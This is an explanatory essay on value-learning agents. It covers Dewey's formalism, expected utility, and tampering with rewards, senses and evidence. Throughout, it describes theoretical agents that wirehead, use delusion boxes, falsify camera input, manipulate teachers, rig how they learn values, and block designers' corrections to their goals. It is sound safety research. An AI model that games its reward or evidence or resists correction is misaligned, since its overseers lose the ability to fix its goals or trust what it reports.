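# Value-learning agents and the incentive to manipulate what they learn

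## Why build an agent that does not yet know its goal?

Value learning is a way of giving an artificial agent a goal without writing it out beforehand. The designers supply a range of possible goals and a rule for what counts as evidence for each. The agent weights each goal by the evidence for it and acts on the weighted mixture. Daniel Dewey proposed the design in *Learning What to Value* (2011), a conference paper about machines far more intelligent than people. Dewey started from I. J. Good's prediction that such machines would repeatedly improve themselves. How well human values fared afterwards would depend on the machines' goals, so it matters how those goals are set.

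Designers can give an agent a goal in two obvious ways. They can train it with rewards, or they can write down exactly what it should bring about. Each method has a serious defect, and the two defects are opposite.

### Choosing by expected utility

In this literature, an agent is any system that acts on an environment and receives input from it in a repeating cycle. Dewey and many others borrow their formulation from Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003). In each cycle, the agent outputs an action and then receives an observation from the environment. The history is the full sequence of actions and observations up to a given time, and a policy is a rule that takes the history and returns the next action.

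A utility function gives each possible history, or each state of the world, a number saying how good it is. An agent rarely knows for certain which history an action will lead to, so it cannot simply pick the best one. It multiplies the utility of each possible history by that history's probability and adds up the results. The total is the action's expected utility:

EU(a) = Σ P(h | a) × U(h)

The sum runs over every history h that could follow action a, and the agent takes the action with the highest total.

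Suppose a delivery robot's utility function assigns 10 to a parcel that arrives in the morning, 7 to one that arrives at noon and 2 to one that arrives in the evening. The ring road always gets the parcel there at noon. The bridge gets it there in the morning if it is open, but if it is closed, the robot has to turn back and the parcel arrives in the evening. Before setting out, the robot assigns a probability of 0.5, called its prior, to the bridge being open. Taking the bridge therefore has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6, compared with 7 for the ring road, so the robot takes the ring road.

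A lorry comes from the direction of the bridge. The robot would see one with probability 0.8 if the bridge were open and 0.2 if it were closed. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior by the probability of the observation in that case, then rescales the results to add up to one. The posterior, or probability after the evidence, that the bridge is open is 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1) = 0.8. The bridge is now worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 = 8.4, so the robot takes it. Seeing the lorry changed the robot's beliefs about the road, but no observation can change the values 10, 7 and 2 in an ordinary agent of this kind.

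Real machines don't work through sums like these over all possible histories. The reason for studying agents that do is an argument from economics. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a March 2008 talk, applies it to AI. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will travel in circles, using up time and energy without ending up any better off by their own standards. According to the expected utility theorem, an agent that avoids every such loss must behave as if it maximized expected utility and updated its probabilities by Bayes' rule. Omohundro expected that machines able to inspect and rewrite themselves would remove these weaknesses one by one and so approach the ideal. The theorem alone does not establish that self-improvement leads there.

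### When reward is the goal

Hutter observes that, except in special cases, designers know neither the environment an agent will operate in nor the utility function it should have. Reinforcement learning deals with the missing utility function by giving the agent a number called the reward, alongside its ordinary observation, in each cycle. The agent acts to maximize the expected sum of rewards r₁ + r₂ + … + rₘ over its lifetime of m cycles, so people can teach it what they want by sending high rewards when the results satisfy them. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, see it as a great advantage of this method that a person can run the agent without being able to define a satisfactory result, as long as they can recognize one.

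Dewey starts from the idealized version of such an agent, Hutter's AIXI. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could produce, gives simpler ones more prior probability, and takes the action with the highest expected sum of rewards. No computer can run it. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected reward averaged over all those environments, weighted by their prior probabilities. Another agent can still do better in a particular environment. AIXI is useful here because its failures come from what it maximizes, not from a lack of intelligence.

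A reinforcement learner maximizes reward. Suppose customers reward the delivery robot by pressing a button when a parcel arrives. As long as they keep control of the button and press it only for parcels, the robot delivers parcels. But deliveries matter in its calculation only because they cause button presses. If another course of action would produce more presses, the formula that sent the robot over the bridge selects that instead. Dewey concludes that reinforcement learning in the real world can only define agents whose goal is to maximize expected reward, and that since people have different goals, such agents will often work at cross-purposes to them. Even if customers rewarded exactly the right deliveries every time, the robot would still have reason to look for a way to bypass them.

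An agent can get rewards without doing its task by manipulating the people who give them. Hutter warned that a sufficiently intelligent agent may manipulate its human teachers psychologically, or threaten them, and regarded this as a general problem with any intelligence superior to ours. An agent can also raise its reward signal by interfering with the source, which researchers call wireheading. The word recalls a 1954 experiment in which Olds and Milner put an electrode into the pleasure centre of rats' brains. According to Omohundro, the rats then refused food and sex and pressed the pleasure button all the time. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) cites the experiment as a real case of wireheading. Everitt and Hutter give the example of a chess program that gets 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. A moderately intelligent program tries to win, but a sufficiently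 intelligent one alters its sensors so that they always report 1. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) applies the idea to language models, describing an agent that can raise its score for writing summaries either by writing better ones or by taking control of the scoring.

Would a very intelligent agent really do this? Hutter thought AIXI would probably resist hacking its own reward, much as most people stay away from hard drugs, because the hack is unlikely to help it survive and a dead agent collects nothing. Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, reach a different answer. They give an AIXI-like agent a "delusion box", a device that can overwrite any part of its input before the agent receives it. Let p be the agent's probability that its environment contains such a box, and let r̄ be the average reward it expects there if it leaves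 the box alone, on a scale from 0 to 1. Using the box is worth at least p × 1. Leaving it alone is worth at most p × r̄ + (1 − p) × 1, even if one generously supposes that the agent would earn perfect rewards in every environment without a box. So the agent uses the box, at the latest, once

p > 1 / (2 − r̄)

An agent earning half the possible reward switches by the time it is two-thirds sure of the box, and one earning 90 per cent of it switches by the time it is about 91 per cent sure. Only an agent that already gets perfect reward has nothing to gain from switching.

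Ring and Orseau also point out that, unlike a drug user, whose judgement suffers, the reinforcement learner can overwrite its reward and leave the rest of its input untouched, so it goes on reasoning and observing the world as well as before. Hutter's point about survival therefore affects how the agent takes over its reward but gives it no reason to refrain.

A machine that has shut itself away with a perfect score may still be dangerous, because it can lose that score, for example if people switch it off. In a second model, Ring and Orseau let the environment change the agent's program, so that the agent can, in effect, die. They argue that the best policy for a reinforcement learner with a delusion box is then the same as that of an agent whose only task is to preserve its own code. They show this for a simple case and for an agent that already knows its environment, and consider it reasonable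 to expect the same of agents that must learn. Dewey similarly worried that an agent that has turned inward may go on acquiring energy, space, time and freedom from interference, so that nothing can cut off its rewards.

All of this concerns agents that choose actions by predicting reward. Whether a neural network *trained* with rewards also chooses actions this way is an empirical question that we can't answer from the definition of AIXI.

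### When the goal is fixed in advance

The obvious repair is to drop the reward channel and have the agent care about the world. Omohundro illustrates the difference with a chess robot that counts its victories in an internal register. If its utility is the number in the register, it does better by running a subprogram that increments the register than by playing chess. If its utility depends on games actually won, incrementing the register achieves nothing. Everitt and Hutter, who credit the argument to Bill Hibbard, compare the two kinds of agent to people offered Robert Nozick's experience machine, which provides the most pleasant delusions but makes its users useless to the real world. A reward maximizer would enter the machine, while a utility maximizer would not. Dewey's version of the utility maximizer, the observation-utility maximizer, scores whole histories with a utility function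 that its designers fix at the start.

Somebody has to write that function, however. This is easy enough for chess, but Everitt and Hutter doubt that anyone can do it for a goal like "make humans happy". They also point out that the agent evaluates the function, so the function must take the agent's internal representation of the world as its input. If that representation is a neural network that its designers cannot read, they don't know what terms to write the goal in. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* also sets reward maximizers aside because they may wirehead, but it treats the difficulty of specifying what people value as a challenge for the agents that would replace them.

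A mistake in an agent's goal would matter less if the designers could correct it later, but Omohundro argues that the agent has reason to stop them. He writes that AIs "will want to preserve their utility functions", because an agent that comes to maximize a different function will generally do worse by its current one. In his example, a malicious arsonist suggests that a book-loving agent adopt the goal of burning books, which would be a disaster by the agent's current values.

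We may be on the agent's side in that example, but the same reasoning would lead an agent to resist a designer who has come to fix a bug. Suppose the delivery robot, with its fixed utilities of 10, 7 and 2, faces the same odds every day, so that the bridge has an expected utility of 8.4 and the ring road 7. The designers discover that rushing over the bridge breaks parcels, and that customers mind this far more than a few hours' delay. They write a better utility function, under which the robot would always take the ring road. The robot evaluates this proposal with its current function, by which accepting the update yields 7 a day and refusing it yields 8.4. It would therefore lose 1.4 for every remaining day of service by accepting. The old function doesn't count breakages, so the reason for the change doesn't affect the calculation. If the robot can block the update at a smaller loss, it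 maximizes expected utility by doing so. It could understand that its designers had made a mistake, but this would not change its decision, because it would still be judging the update by the old function.

Omohundro allows three exceptions to the rule that an agent will try to preserve its utility function, but none of them helps a designer who needs to fix a bug in that function. First, the function might refer to itself, for instance by valuing the time during which the stored function equals zero. Second, storing the function might take so much memory that the agent gains by deleting parts it expects never to use. Third, an agent in a conflict might gain by adding a visible taste for revenge to its goals, because that makes its threats credible.

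The two defects are awkwardly connected. The fixed-utility agent judges every future by its present utility function. This is why it leaves its reward register alone, since a future with a falsified register scores badly, and also why it resists correction.

### Learning the goal instead

Value learning is meant to combine the strengths of both designs. A value learner's goal concerns the world rather than a reward signal, but the agent starts out uncertain which utility function is right. It assigns a probability to each of many candidates, updates these probabilities as the robot updated its opinion of the bridge, and maximizes the average of the candidates weighted by their probabilities. Dewey claims that designers could use this method to get an agent to learn and maximize any initially unknown utility function, provided they tell it what counts as evidence about that function. This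 specification is the evidence rule, written P(U | history), which determines how strongly each history supports each utility function U. The people whose values the agent is supposed to learn and serve are its principal.

For the delivery robot, "fast" and "unbroken" would now both be candidate goals. A customer's complaint about a smashed vase would shift probability from "fast" to "unbroken", and the robot would slow down without anyone changing its program. Omohundro's argument still applies, since the agent has reason to protect its evidence rule. The hope is that if the rule lets the agent learn from what its principal says and does, protecting the rule might include listening to the principal.

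The agent keeps acting while it learns, and its actions affect what evidence it gets. The robot, for example, decides which customers to ask and how to word the question. If "fast" is an easier goal to score well on than "unbroken", and customers who have not yet opened their parcels nearly always praise the speed, the robot could favour the easier goal by asking those customers. Everitt and Hutter make a more general claim: the most straightforward versions of agents that infer a person's goals from behaviour may have reason to alter their own sensory input so that the evidence favours a utility function that is easier to satisfy. This looks much like wireheading, except that the agent tampers with evidence about the goal instead of the reward signal.

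Everitt and Hutter also found the existing proposals, including Dewey's, speculative or vague. In their comparison, reinforcement learning is easy to control but does not avoid wireheading, while the utility agent avoids wireheading but is not easy to control. For value learning, they enter "Depends" on both counts and list the evidence rule as the part for the designer to specify. So the question about Dewey's proposal is whether a value learner stays open to revised values as its principal reveals them, or finds reasons to manipulate the evidence it learns them from.

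## How does an observation-utility maximizer decide, and would it tamper with its goal or its senses?

Dewey's observation-utility maximizer differs from AIXI in one term of its formula. AIXI adds up the rewards in each possible future, whereas Dewey's agent applies a utility function U to the complete history, past and future together. Equation (2) of *Learning What to Value* gives the action yₖ that it takes in cycle k:

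yₖ = arg max Σ U(yx≤ₘ) × P(yx≤ₘ | yx<ₖ yₖ)

The letters y and x stand for actions and observations, and m is the agent's last cycle. The history up to now is yx<ₖ, and yx≤ₘ is a complete history. P is the probability the agent assigns to that complete history, given what has happened so far and the action it is considering. The sum runs over every possible next observation and all possible later actions and observations. "Arg max" means that the agent takes the action with the largest sum. When only one cycle is left, this is the calculation the delivery robot used to choose between the bridge and the ring road.

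The agent's own later actions belong to the complete history too, so P must include a forecast of what the agent itself will do.

### Would it rewrite its utility function?

Dewey thinks such an agent would not take control of U the way AIXI would take control of its reward. Like Omohundro's book-loving agent, it judges a proposed rewrite of U by the U it has now, so it leaves U alone even if rewriting it would be easy. He applies the same reasoning to memory, since the agent gains nothing by its present standards from misleading its future self.

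In *Embedded Agency*, a survey of the problems facing agents that are part of the world they act on, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) explain the difference using a box that issues rewards. An agent whose goal is a high output from the box has a reason to break into it. If the agent instead uses the box as it currently is to score the expected outcome of each plan, the plan to break in scores badly and, they write, "the problem vanishes".

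Whether the agent changes its goal depends on the forecast inside P. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) study an agent whose action at every step can include replacing its utility function with any other. They deliberately exaggerate its powers because an agent that leaves its goal alone under these conditions will also do so when it has fewer opportunities to change it. They then compare three ways the agent might calculate an action's value.

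The delivery robot illustrates all three. With its utilities on a scale from 0 to 1, it expects 0.84 a day from the bridge, and each day counts nine-tenths as much as the day before. If it keeps its utility function, its future is worth 0.84 + 0.9 × 0.84 + … = 8.4. If it switched this morning to a function that gives 1 to everything, it would still deliver today's parcel, but from tomorrow it would stay in the depot, which is worth 0 by the original function.

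| Agent | Scores the future with | Expects its later actions to follow | Value of keeping the function | Value of switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | the function it will have by then | either policy | 8.4 | 10 |
| Ignorant | its present function | its present policy | 8.4 | 8.4 |
| Realistic | its present function | the policy it will really have | 8.4 | 0.84 |

The hedonistic agent changes its utility function, and Everitt and colleagues prove that, by the agent's own calculation, no policy is better than one that permanently sets utility to 1. They imagine a chess program that plays through a text interface and finds that the interface also accepts a command to reset its utility function. A hedonistic program submits the command and then only has to prevent anyone from reversing it. The ignorant agent is indifferent to the change, so it may wreck its own program by accident.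 A realistic agent keeps playing chess, because a future self that is content with any result would win fewer games.

For the realistic agent, Everitt and colleagues prove that if its first policy is optimal, every policy it later switches to is also optimal by the original utility function, on any history it actually reaches. Hibbard had proved a weaker result in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2012), that an agent which changes itself only for a strict improvement will never change itself. The theorem by Everitt and colleagues also covers agents that break ties arbitrarily.

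Dewey's argument is therefore sound for an agent whose P correctly forecasts what a rewritten version of itself would do. But the proof covers only perfect optimizers that know the effect of every modification. Everitt and colleagues leave to future work agents that have to learn those effects. They also assume that utility doesn't depend on the modifications themselves, which excludes functions such as Omohundro's self-referring utility function, under which a rewrite could be valuable for its own sake.

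### Would it tamper with its senses?

The theorem doesn't rule out input tampering. The chess program could still alter the software that runs the board to report wins that never happened. Its utility function would stay the same, but the information going into it would be false.

Dewey argues that tampering leaves evidence in the agent's history, which includes its actions and therefore anything it did to its sensors. A well-designed U accounts for how reliable those sensors are, so U would give little weight to observations made after the interference as evidence about the world. Tampering would therefore not lead to histories with high utility.

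This may be true of a well-designed U, but equation (2) doesn't supply one. Suppose the delivery robot's designers give it a point for every camera frame that shows a parcel on a doorstep. The robot could print one such frame and tape it over the lens. Its history would then contain the taping, followed by a thousand frames of a parcel on a doorstep, and the robot would score a thousand points because U counts only the frames. To discount those frames, the designers would have to know in advance which sequences of motor commands amount to covering the lens, parking in front of a poster, or reprogramming the camera.

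Ring and Orseau argue that a whole class of fixed utility functions fails like this. Besides the reinforcement learner, they gave their delusion box to a goal-seeking agent. Its utility is 1 when its observations satisfy a fixed test and 0 otherwise, and it prefers to pass early, so that passing n steps from now is worth 2⁻ⁿ. Say that honest work takes l steps, while the shortest sequence of observations that would pass has length s. If the agent believes with probability p that there is a box, programming the box to output that sequence is worth at least p × 2⁻ˢ. Doing without the box is worth at most 2⁻ˡ. So the agent uses it, at the latest, once

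p > 2ˢ⁻ˡ

If the honest route takes ten steps and three observations would be enough, the threshold is 1/128. The reinforcement learner's threshold never falls below one half.

In this model, the program that the agent sends to the box is part of its action, so the history contains a full record of the deception, as Dewey's argument requires. This record makes no difference, because the goal-seeker's utility depends only on observations. Unlike the reinforcement learner, the goal-seeker also blinds itself, because it has to replace its view of the world to pass its test.

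Of the four agents that Ring and Orseau examined, only the knowledge-seeking agent would not keep using the box. Its utility is higher when its history was less probable beforehand, and it learns nothing about the outside world from data it wrote itself. Because its goal is knowledge, it is of little use to someone who wants parcels delivered.

### Basing utility on a model of the world

Hibbard wanted a remedy that would work for ordinary goals. His agent computes utility in two steps. From its actions and observations it first infers the most probable model of its environment, q. The model has internal variables, z, some of which the agent may never observe directly. Utility is a function of these variables, averaged over the values they might have:

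u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) × u_q(h, z)

Hibbard got the idea from thinking about his dogs. As he wrote, he could not see or hear them, but he believed they were resting in the kitchen, and he judged their happiness by that belief. Watching a film that evening would change what he saw and heard, but not what he believed about the dogs. The result of the two steps is still a function of the history, so it fits into equation (2) as one way of writing U.

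In one of his two small examples, a switch keeps its position for four steps and then takes a random position. The agent scores 1 each time it correctly predicts the next position. If it watches the switch, it is certain on three steps out of four and guesses on the other, for an average of 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.875. It could use a delusion box to write its own observations, but its score depends on the switch in its model. With the box on, it would lose track of the switch and average 0.5, so it leaves the box off.

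The proof for the other example is similar. If the agent thinks that a yes-or-no variable is "yes" with probability p, its best guess is worth p or 1 − p, whichever is larger, so it does better the further p is from one half. The agent must keep observing to keep p far from one half, because one of the variables departs from its regular pattern on one step in a hundred. Feeding itself false data doesn't help, because its learned model includes the box and the agent therefore knows that such data carry no information.

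Hibbard acknowledges that two examples are not a general proof. He also notes that in a fully predictable environment, an agent with the right model would no longer need to look, so it would lose this reason to avoid the box. Both of his agents only need to guess correctly. An agent that had to change something in the world, such as moving a parcel, would have another reason to avoid the box, because deluding itself would not bring about the change.

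Connecting the goal to the model is harder. The designers write the utility function before the agent has learned anything, so they can't refer to the model's variables by name. Instead, they supply a specification, such as "John Smith is healthy" with an address and some photographs, that something in the finished model has to match. If nothing does, the agent fails or keeps searching. Hibbard assumes a matching algorithm but doesn't give one. A later essay, *The Pointers Problem*, argues that the conceptual difficulty lies more in making this connection than in the values themselves.

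### Fake diamonds

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, by Everitt, Hutter and two co-authors, illustrates input tampering in a small grid where the agent can push rocks and diamonds around. The agent gains reward for diamonds in a goal area and loses reward for rocks there, but the reward function relies on the agent's latest view of that area, and the view covers only four tiles. Stepping on one special tile adds a fake diamond to the view, and stepping on another adds a fake rock. The fakes stay in the view as the agent moves, until adding a fifth fake clears them all. There is one real diamond, and the agent can complete the intended task in two moves. However, it gets the most reward by filling its view with fake diamonds and then visiting the goal area.

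In this example, the agent and the reward function share a camera. This slightly discourages the agent from tampering with the camera, because it may need an accurate view to navigate. If they had separate cameras, the agent could falsify the reward function's view and navigate with its own.

One remedy, proposed by Hibbard, is to base the reward on the agent's beliefs. This can work in the grid because the agent sees the real diamond before any fakes are on its lens, and can clear the fakes later. A model trained to predict future views therefore has to track where the real diamond is. For the remedy to work, the reward function must interpret those beliefs accurately, and the observations must at least sometimes reveal whether the task is done.

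Changes to the agent's model can cause a further problem. A computer stores a belief as numbers, and the pair (0.9, 0.1) might mean 90 per cent confidence in the first possibility under one model and 10 per cent under another. A reward function that takes these numbers as input would then favour the opposite behaviour, although nothing in the world had changed. An agent that anticipates this may have a reason to protect its model from further training. It no longer has that reason if it plans as though its present model will choose all its later actions, provided that the reward function stays fixed and the model affects the world only through the agent's actions.

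The other remedy is to give the reward function the whole history of actions and observations, which makes it what Dewey called an observation-utility function. The function can then check exactly which policy the agent has followed. So if some deterministic policy reliably performs the task, a reward function can avoid the tampering problem by giving reward only as long as the agent has followed that policy. In the grid, it would reward one step up, one step to the right and then standing still.

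Everitt and his co-authors concede that this has little practical use, since anyone who could write such a function could usually install the policy directly. Designers want a function that recognizes when a task is finished and leaves the agent to find an efficient way of doing it.

### Every agent fits the formula

Dewey had used the same construction for a different purpose. An earlier draft of his paper was circulating by April 2011, when Tyler (2011) posted part of its abstract to an online discussion group. One appendix argued that extremely intelligent reward maximizers behave badly. Dewey wrote that it would have been convenient to find a characteristic behaviour for observation-utility maximizers too, but that there can't be one, because every agent is an observation-utility maximizer.

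The proof starts with any agent and the rule A that gives its next action for each history. The utility function U is 1 for a complete history in which every action is the one A gives, and 0 for every other history. An agent maximizing U takes A's action in every cycle, because a single departure would permanently reduce its utility to 0. It therefore behaves exactly like the original agent. Everitt and colleagues use a step-by-step version, in which each action that agrees with A earns full utility.

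So an agent that tapes over its own lens can be written in Dewey's form. AIXI can too, with a much less contrived function. If U is the sum of the rewards in the history, equation (2) describes an agent that seeks out the delusion box. Even Omohundro's traveller, who keeps circling between Memphis, New York and Chicago, maximizes a utility function that gives 1 to histories of going in circles. We can't predict anything an agent will do from knowing only that it maximizes some function of its history.

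In forum comments on the proof, one reader described an agent that takes A when offered A or B, B when offered B or C, and C when offered C or A, and claimed that no utility function produces this behaviour. That is correct if utility can depend only on what the agent ends up with. But a history also includes what was on offer, so U can give 1 to taking A from the first pair, B from the second and C from the third.

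Another critic accepted the construction but called it a Texas sharpshooter's utility function, after the marksman who shoots at a barn and then paints a target around the hole. The maximizer has to run a copy of the original agent to find out which action gets a 1. It then labels the copy's choice "1" and carries it out, so the label plays no part in the choice. A defender replied that the maximizer does assign utilities to its possible actions and take the highest, which is all the definition requires, and that any computable agent can be simulated in this way. The defender makes a good case for the theorem but concedes most of the critic's point, because a utility function that we can calculate only by copying the agent can't help us predict the agent. Dewey left the passage out of the published paper.

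Everitt and colleagues can prove results about agents with utility functions because they require that utility not depend on whether the agent has modified itself. Dewey's argument about the senses also needs a restriction, that U discounts tampered observations, but this is much harder to write down because it requires an account of what counts as tampering.

Heinisch, in *Universal agents and utility functions*, proposed replacing AIXI's rewards with a utility function. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, later did this rigorously for agents with infinite lifetimes. They prove that an optimal policy exists if the utility function is continuous, which roughly means that two histories that agree for long enough must have nearly the same utility. Without continuity, there may be no best policy. Suppose a button gives utility 1 − 1/t if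 the agent first presses it at step t. Pressing at step 10 gives 0.9 and pressing at step 100 gives 0.99, so waiting one more step is always better, but an agent that waits forever gets nothing.

The utility function must also assign a value to histories that break off, because some of the environments that AIXI considers stop producing observations. In one example, a safe action pays 1 per step, while a risky action pays 2 but has an even chance of ending the history first. The first step has a weight of one half, and each later step has half the weight of the one before. Always playing safe is then worth 1. Always taking the risk is worth 2/3 if the end of the history means death and no further reward. But Wyeth and Hutter point out that the end of a prediction could also mean that the agent doesn't know what comes next, in which case it might assume the worst continuation. In this example,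 even the worst continuation pays 1 per step, so always taking the risk is worth 4/3 and becomes the better choice.

Wyeth and Hutter think a utility function that users can specify may be desirable for alignment, but their conditions don't determine which function to choose. With suitable discounting, the function that counts camera frames of parcels on doorsteps is continuous, yet the robot's best policy may still be to tape over its lens.

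### The price of a fixed goal

The designers therefore have to build every safeguard against input tampering into U before the agent starts. If they forget to rule out taping a picture over the lens and try to add that rule later, a realistic agent will resist, as the delivery robot had reason to block the fix for broken parcels. Everitt and colleagues list resistance to modification as the main risk of agents of this kind.

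They give two further examples of what such an agent might undo. Designers sometimes make a learning agent take occasional random actions so that it doesn't settle on a wrong picture of the world. Random actions typically lower expected utility, so a realistic agent may remove that part of its program. And if its utility function changes as it learns, it will want to modify itself to stop learning, because it judges all later functions by its present one. Designers who want an agent to learn its goal therefore have to build the learning into a single utility function that the agent will want to keep, rather than replace one function with the next as the evidence comes in.

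## How does a value learner decide when its utility function is unknown?

Dewey's value learner does its learning inside the calculation that chooses each action. Equation (3) of *Learning What to Value* keeps the outer part of equation (2) and replaces the single utility function with a weighted average over a pool of candidates:

yₖ = arg max Σ P₁(yx≤ₘ | yx<ₖ yₖ) × [ Σ U(yx≤ₘ) × P₂(U | yx≤ₘ) ]

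The outer sum runs over complete histories, as before, and the sum in brackets runs over the candidate utility functions. P₁ is the forecast written as P in equation (2), and P₂ is the evidence rule. An agent could therefore forecast very well and still have a very poor evidence rule.

P₂ depends on the complete history, up to the agent's last cycle m, not just the history so far. The agent scores each possible future using the beliefs about value that it would hold at the end of that future. If a customer complains about a smashed vase in one possible future, the delivery robot puts more weight on "unbroken" when it scores that whole future, including the deliveries before the complaint.

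### Why the agent has to use its future beliefs

The online post *Value learners & wireheading* explains this feature with a drone delivering a sandwich. The recipient is either at home or at work, and the drone can find out which at a small cost. Its pool contains two utility functions, one for delivering to the home and one for the workplace.

Suppose home and the workplace are equally likely to be the right place, a delivery is worth 1 at the right place and 0 at the wrong one, and asking subtracts 0.1. If the drone asks and hears "home", its evidence rule puts all the weight on the home function, and flying home is worth 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. If it hears "work", flying to the workplace is also worth 0.9, so asking is worth 0.9 either way. If the drone flies home without asking, each function keeps a weight of one half, and the flight is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5. The flight is still worth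 0.5 if the drone later discovers whether it guessed right, because half of its futures would then be worth 1 and the other half 0. The drone therefore asks, because 0.9 is more than 0.5.

Now suppose the drone judged these futures by its current values, half "home" and half "work". A flight home after hearing "home" would be worth 0.5, the same as a guess, and asking would subtract 0.1, leaving 0.4. The drone would therefore never ask, even though it could foresee that asking would get the sandwich to the right place.

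*Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) shows how easily a designer can make this mistake. In its example, an agent can bake one cake or cause three deaths. The agent considers two utility functions equally likely, one that counts cakes and one that counts deaths, and it can ask which is correct. In the faulty formula, the probability that a function is correct depends only on the evidence so far and the action under consideration. In the sound formula, it depends on the world that results, including the answer the agent hears there. Under the faulty formula, asking is worth 0.25 × (1 + 3) = 1, while causing the deaths without asking is worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. Under the sound formula, asking is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2, so the agent asks. Armstrong calls the error the naïve Cake or Death problem and expects an agent that makes it to resist changes to its values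 generally.

In a machine that can modify itself, the error could be permanent. *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) describes a system that learns from labelled examples and currently gives high ratings to worlds full of cheap animatronic figures that mimic happy people. The system predicts that more examples would lower those ratings and lead it to build fewer figures. That is a loss by its current ratings, so it may delete the part of its program that learns. An agent that follows equation (3) lacks this reason to delete it, because it scores a future containing the extra examples by the ratings those examples support. Dewey also claims that such an agent cannot deliberately raise a candidate's probability if its evidence rule is well behaved. This stronger claim needs separate examination.

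Averaging over the candidates also matters, because a drone that used only the most likely utility function would stop asking questions. If it were 51 per cent sure that the recipient was at home, it would judge its options by the home function alone, scoring a flight home at 1 and asking at no more than 0.9. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 21*, a reading-group guide to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), one reader objected that averaging produces hybrid behaviour that serves no goal well. The reader argued that children who work out what an adult is trying to do settle on the most likely goal.

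Armstrong also finds a trace of the faulty formula in Dewey's own paper, which doesn't distinguish between worlds that the agent can't tell apart. Suppose the drone could hand the sandwich to a courier who knows where the recipient is but never reports back. The sandwich arrives in either case, so using the courier should be worth 1. But the drone's history is the same in both worlds, so the home function can only give it 0.5, for an even chance that the sandwich went to the home. The work function does the same, and the average of 0.5 makes the courier look no better than guessing. Armstrong's version attaches both the utilities and their probabilities to worlds instead of histories, so it correctly values the courier at 1.

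### The average is itself a fixed utility function

The sum in brackets in equation (3) takes in a complete history and returns a number. We can give it a name:

Ū(h) = Σ P₂(U | h) × U(h)

If we put Ū in place of U in equation (2), we get equation (3) back. The drone shows what has happened:

| Complete history | Weight on "home" | Weight on "work" | Ū |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks, hears "home", flies home | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
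| Asks, hears "home", flies to work | 1 | 0 | −0.1 |
| Asks, hears "work", flies to work | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Asks, hears "work", flies home | 0 | 1 | −0.1 |
| Flies home without asking | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Flies to work without asking | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A drone given the last column as an ordinary utility function would behave exactly like the value learner. Every value learner is therefore an observation-utility maximizer. The converse also holds, because an observation-utility maximizer is a value learner with only one utility function in its pool.

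The designers can use Ū to predict what the agent will do because Ū is built from parts they wrote, whereas the function in Dewey's unpublished appendix only copies an agent. Armstrong points out that the designers don't need to store the candidates separately, as long as the agent can calculate or estimate the weighted sum.

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) give the same reduction in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, using "reward function" for a function of complete histories. They warn that the combined function Ū hides how the agent learns. A score of 0.5 might come from two equally weighted candidates that give 1 and 0, or from a single candidate that gives 0.5. Ū alone therefore doesn't show whether the learning process is riggable, meaning that the agent can shift the process's expected result, so one has to look at the evidence rule.

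The reduction also lets results about fixed utility functions carry over to value learners. For example, the continuity condition that Wyeth and Hutter set for agents with infinite lifetimes applies to Ū, and some natural evidence rules violate it. Suppose the principal may speak once, at any time, and the remark changes the score of every earlier delivery. Two histories could agree for a million silent steps and still differ greatly in utility because the principal speaks at the next step in only one of them. Dewey's agent doesn't have this problem because it has a last cycle.

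### What stays frozen

The theorem of Everitt and colleagues also applies here, so a realistic value learner keeps Ū, that is, both its pool of candidate utility functions and its rule for weighting them by the evidence. As evidence comes in, only the weights change.

Suppose the sandwich drone's rule treats the location of the recipient's phone as proof of where the recipient is. The designers then learn that the recipient leaves the phone at work one day in five, and they write a better rule that would send the drone to the recipient's home on those days. The old rule counts each of those flights as going to the wrong place, so by that rule, accepting the change would lower the drone's utility by an average of 0.2 a day. The drone therefore has the same kind of reason to block the change as the delivery robot had to block the fix for broken parcels. Its uncertainty about the right utility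 function doesn't remove that reason, because it is still certain that the phone shows where the recipient is.

The designers could have avoided this by writing a rule that treats their own announcements as evidence. The drone would then have flown home on hearing that the phone was at the office without its owner, with no change to its program. So a value learner can accept corrections if its designers provide for them in its evidence rule before it starts. They can't simply leave the rule open for people to edit later. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that a learning process people can modify while it is running will almost certainly be riggable, and that designs which avoid this need a great deal "sorted out rigorously in advance".

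This weakens the original hope considerably but doesn't destroy it. The designers of a value learner must get its method of finding the goal right, whereas the designers of a fixed-goal robot must get the goal itself right. Specifying the method may be easier, just as it is easier to tell someone how to look up a telephone number than to know it by heart, but an error would be just as serious. *Value learners & wireheading* makes the similar point that the formal guarantees help with safety only if we understand and trust the overall function that the agent evaluates at the end of its history.

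### Bostrom's sealed envelope

Bostrom gives a more encouraging example of a fixed goal, recounted in Petersen's *Machines learning values* (2020). Someone writes down a set of values, seals the paper in an envelope, and gives an AI the goal of realizing those values. The AI doesn't know what is on the paper, but it can study the person who wrote it, guess what that person would write, and revise its guesses. In Bostrom's words, learning "changes only the AI's beliefs about the goal."

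An AI with this goal has no reason to protect its current guess about what is in the envelope. If it thinks the paper says to work fast and then learns that the writer hated broken crockery, that information helps it do what it was already trying to do. It would resist only an attempt to give it a different envelope. Petersen adds that it would have little incentive to harm people while it was still learning the values inside, since it would think that harming them probably violated those values.

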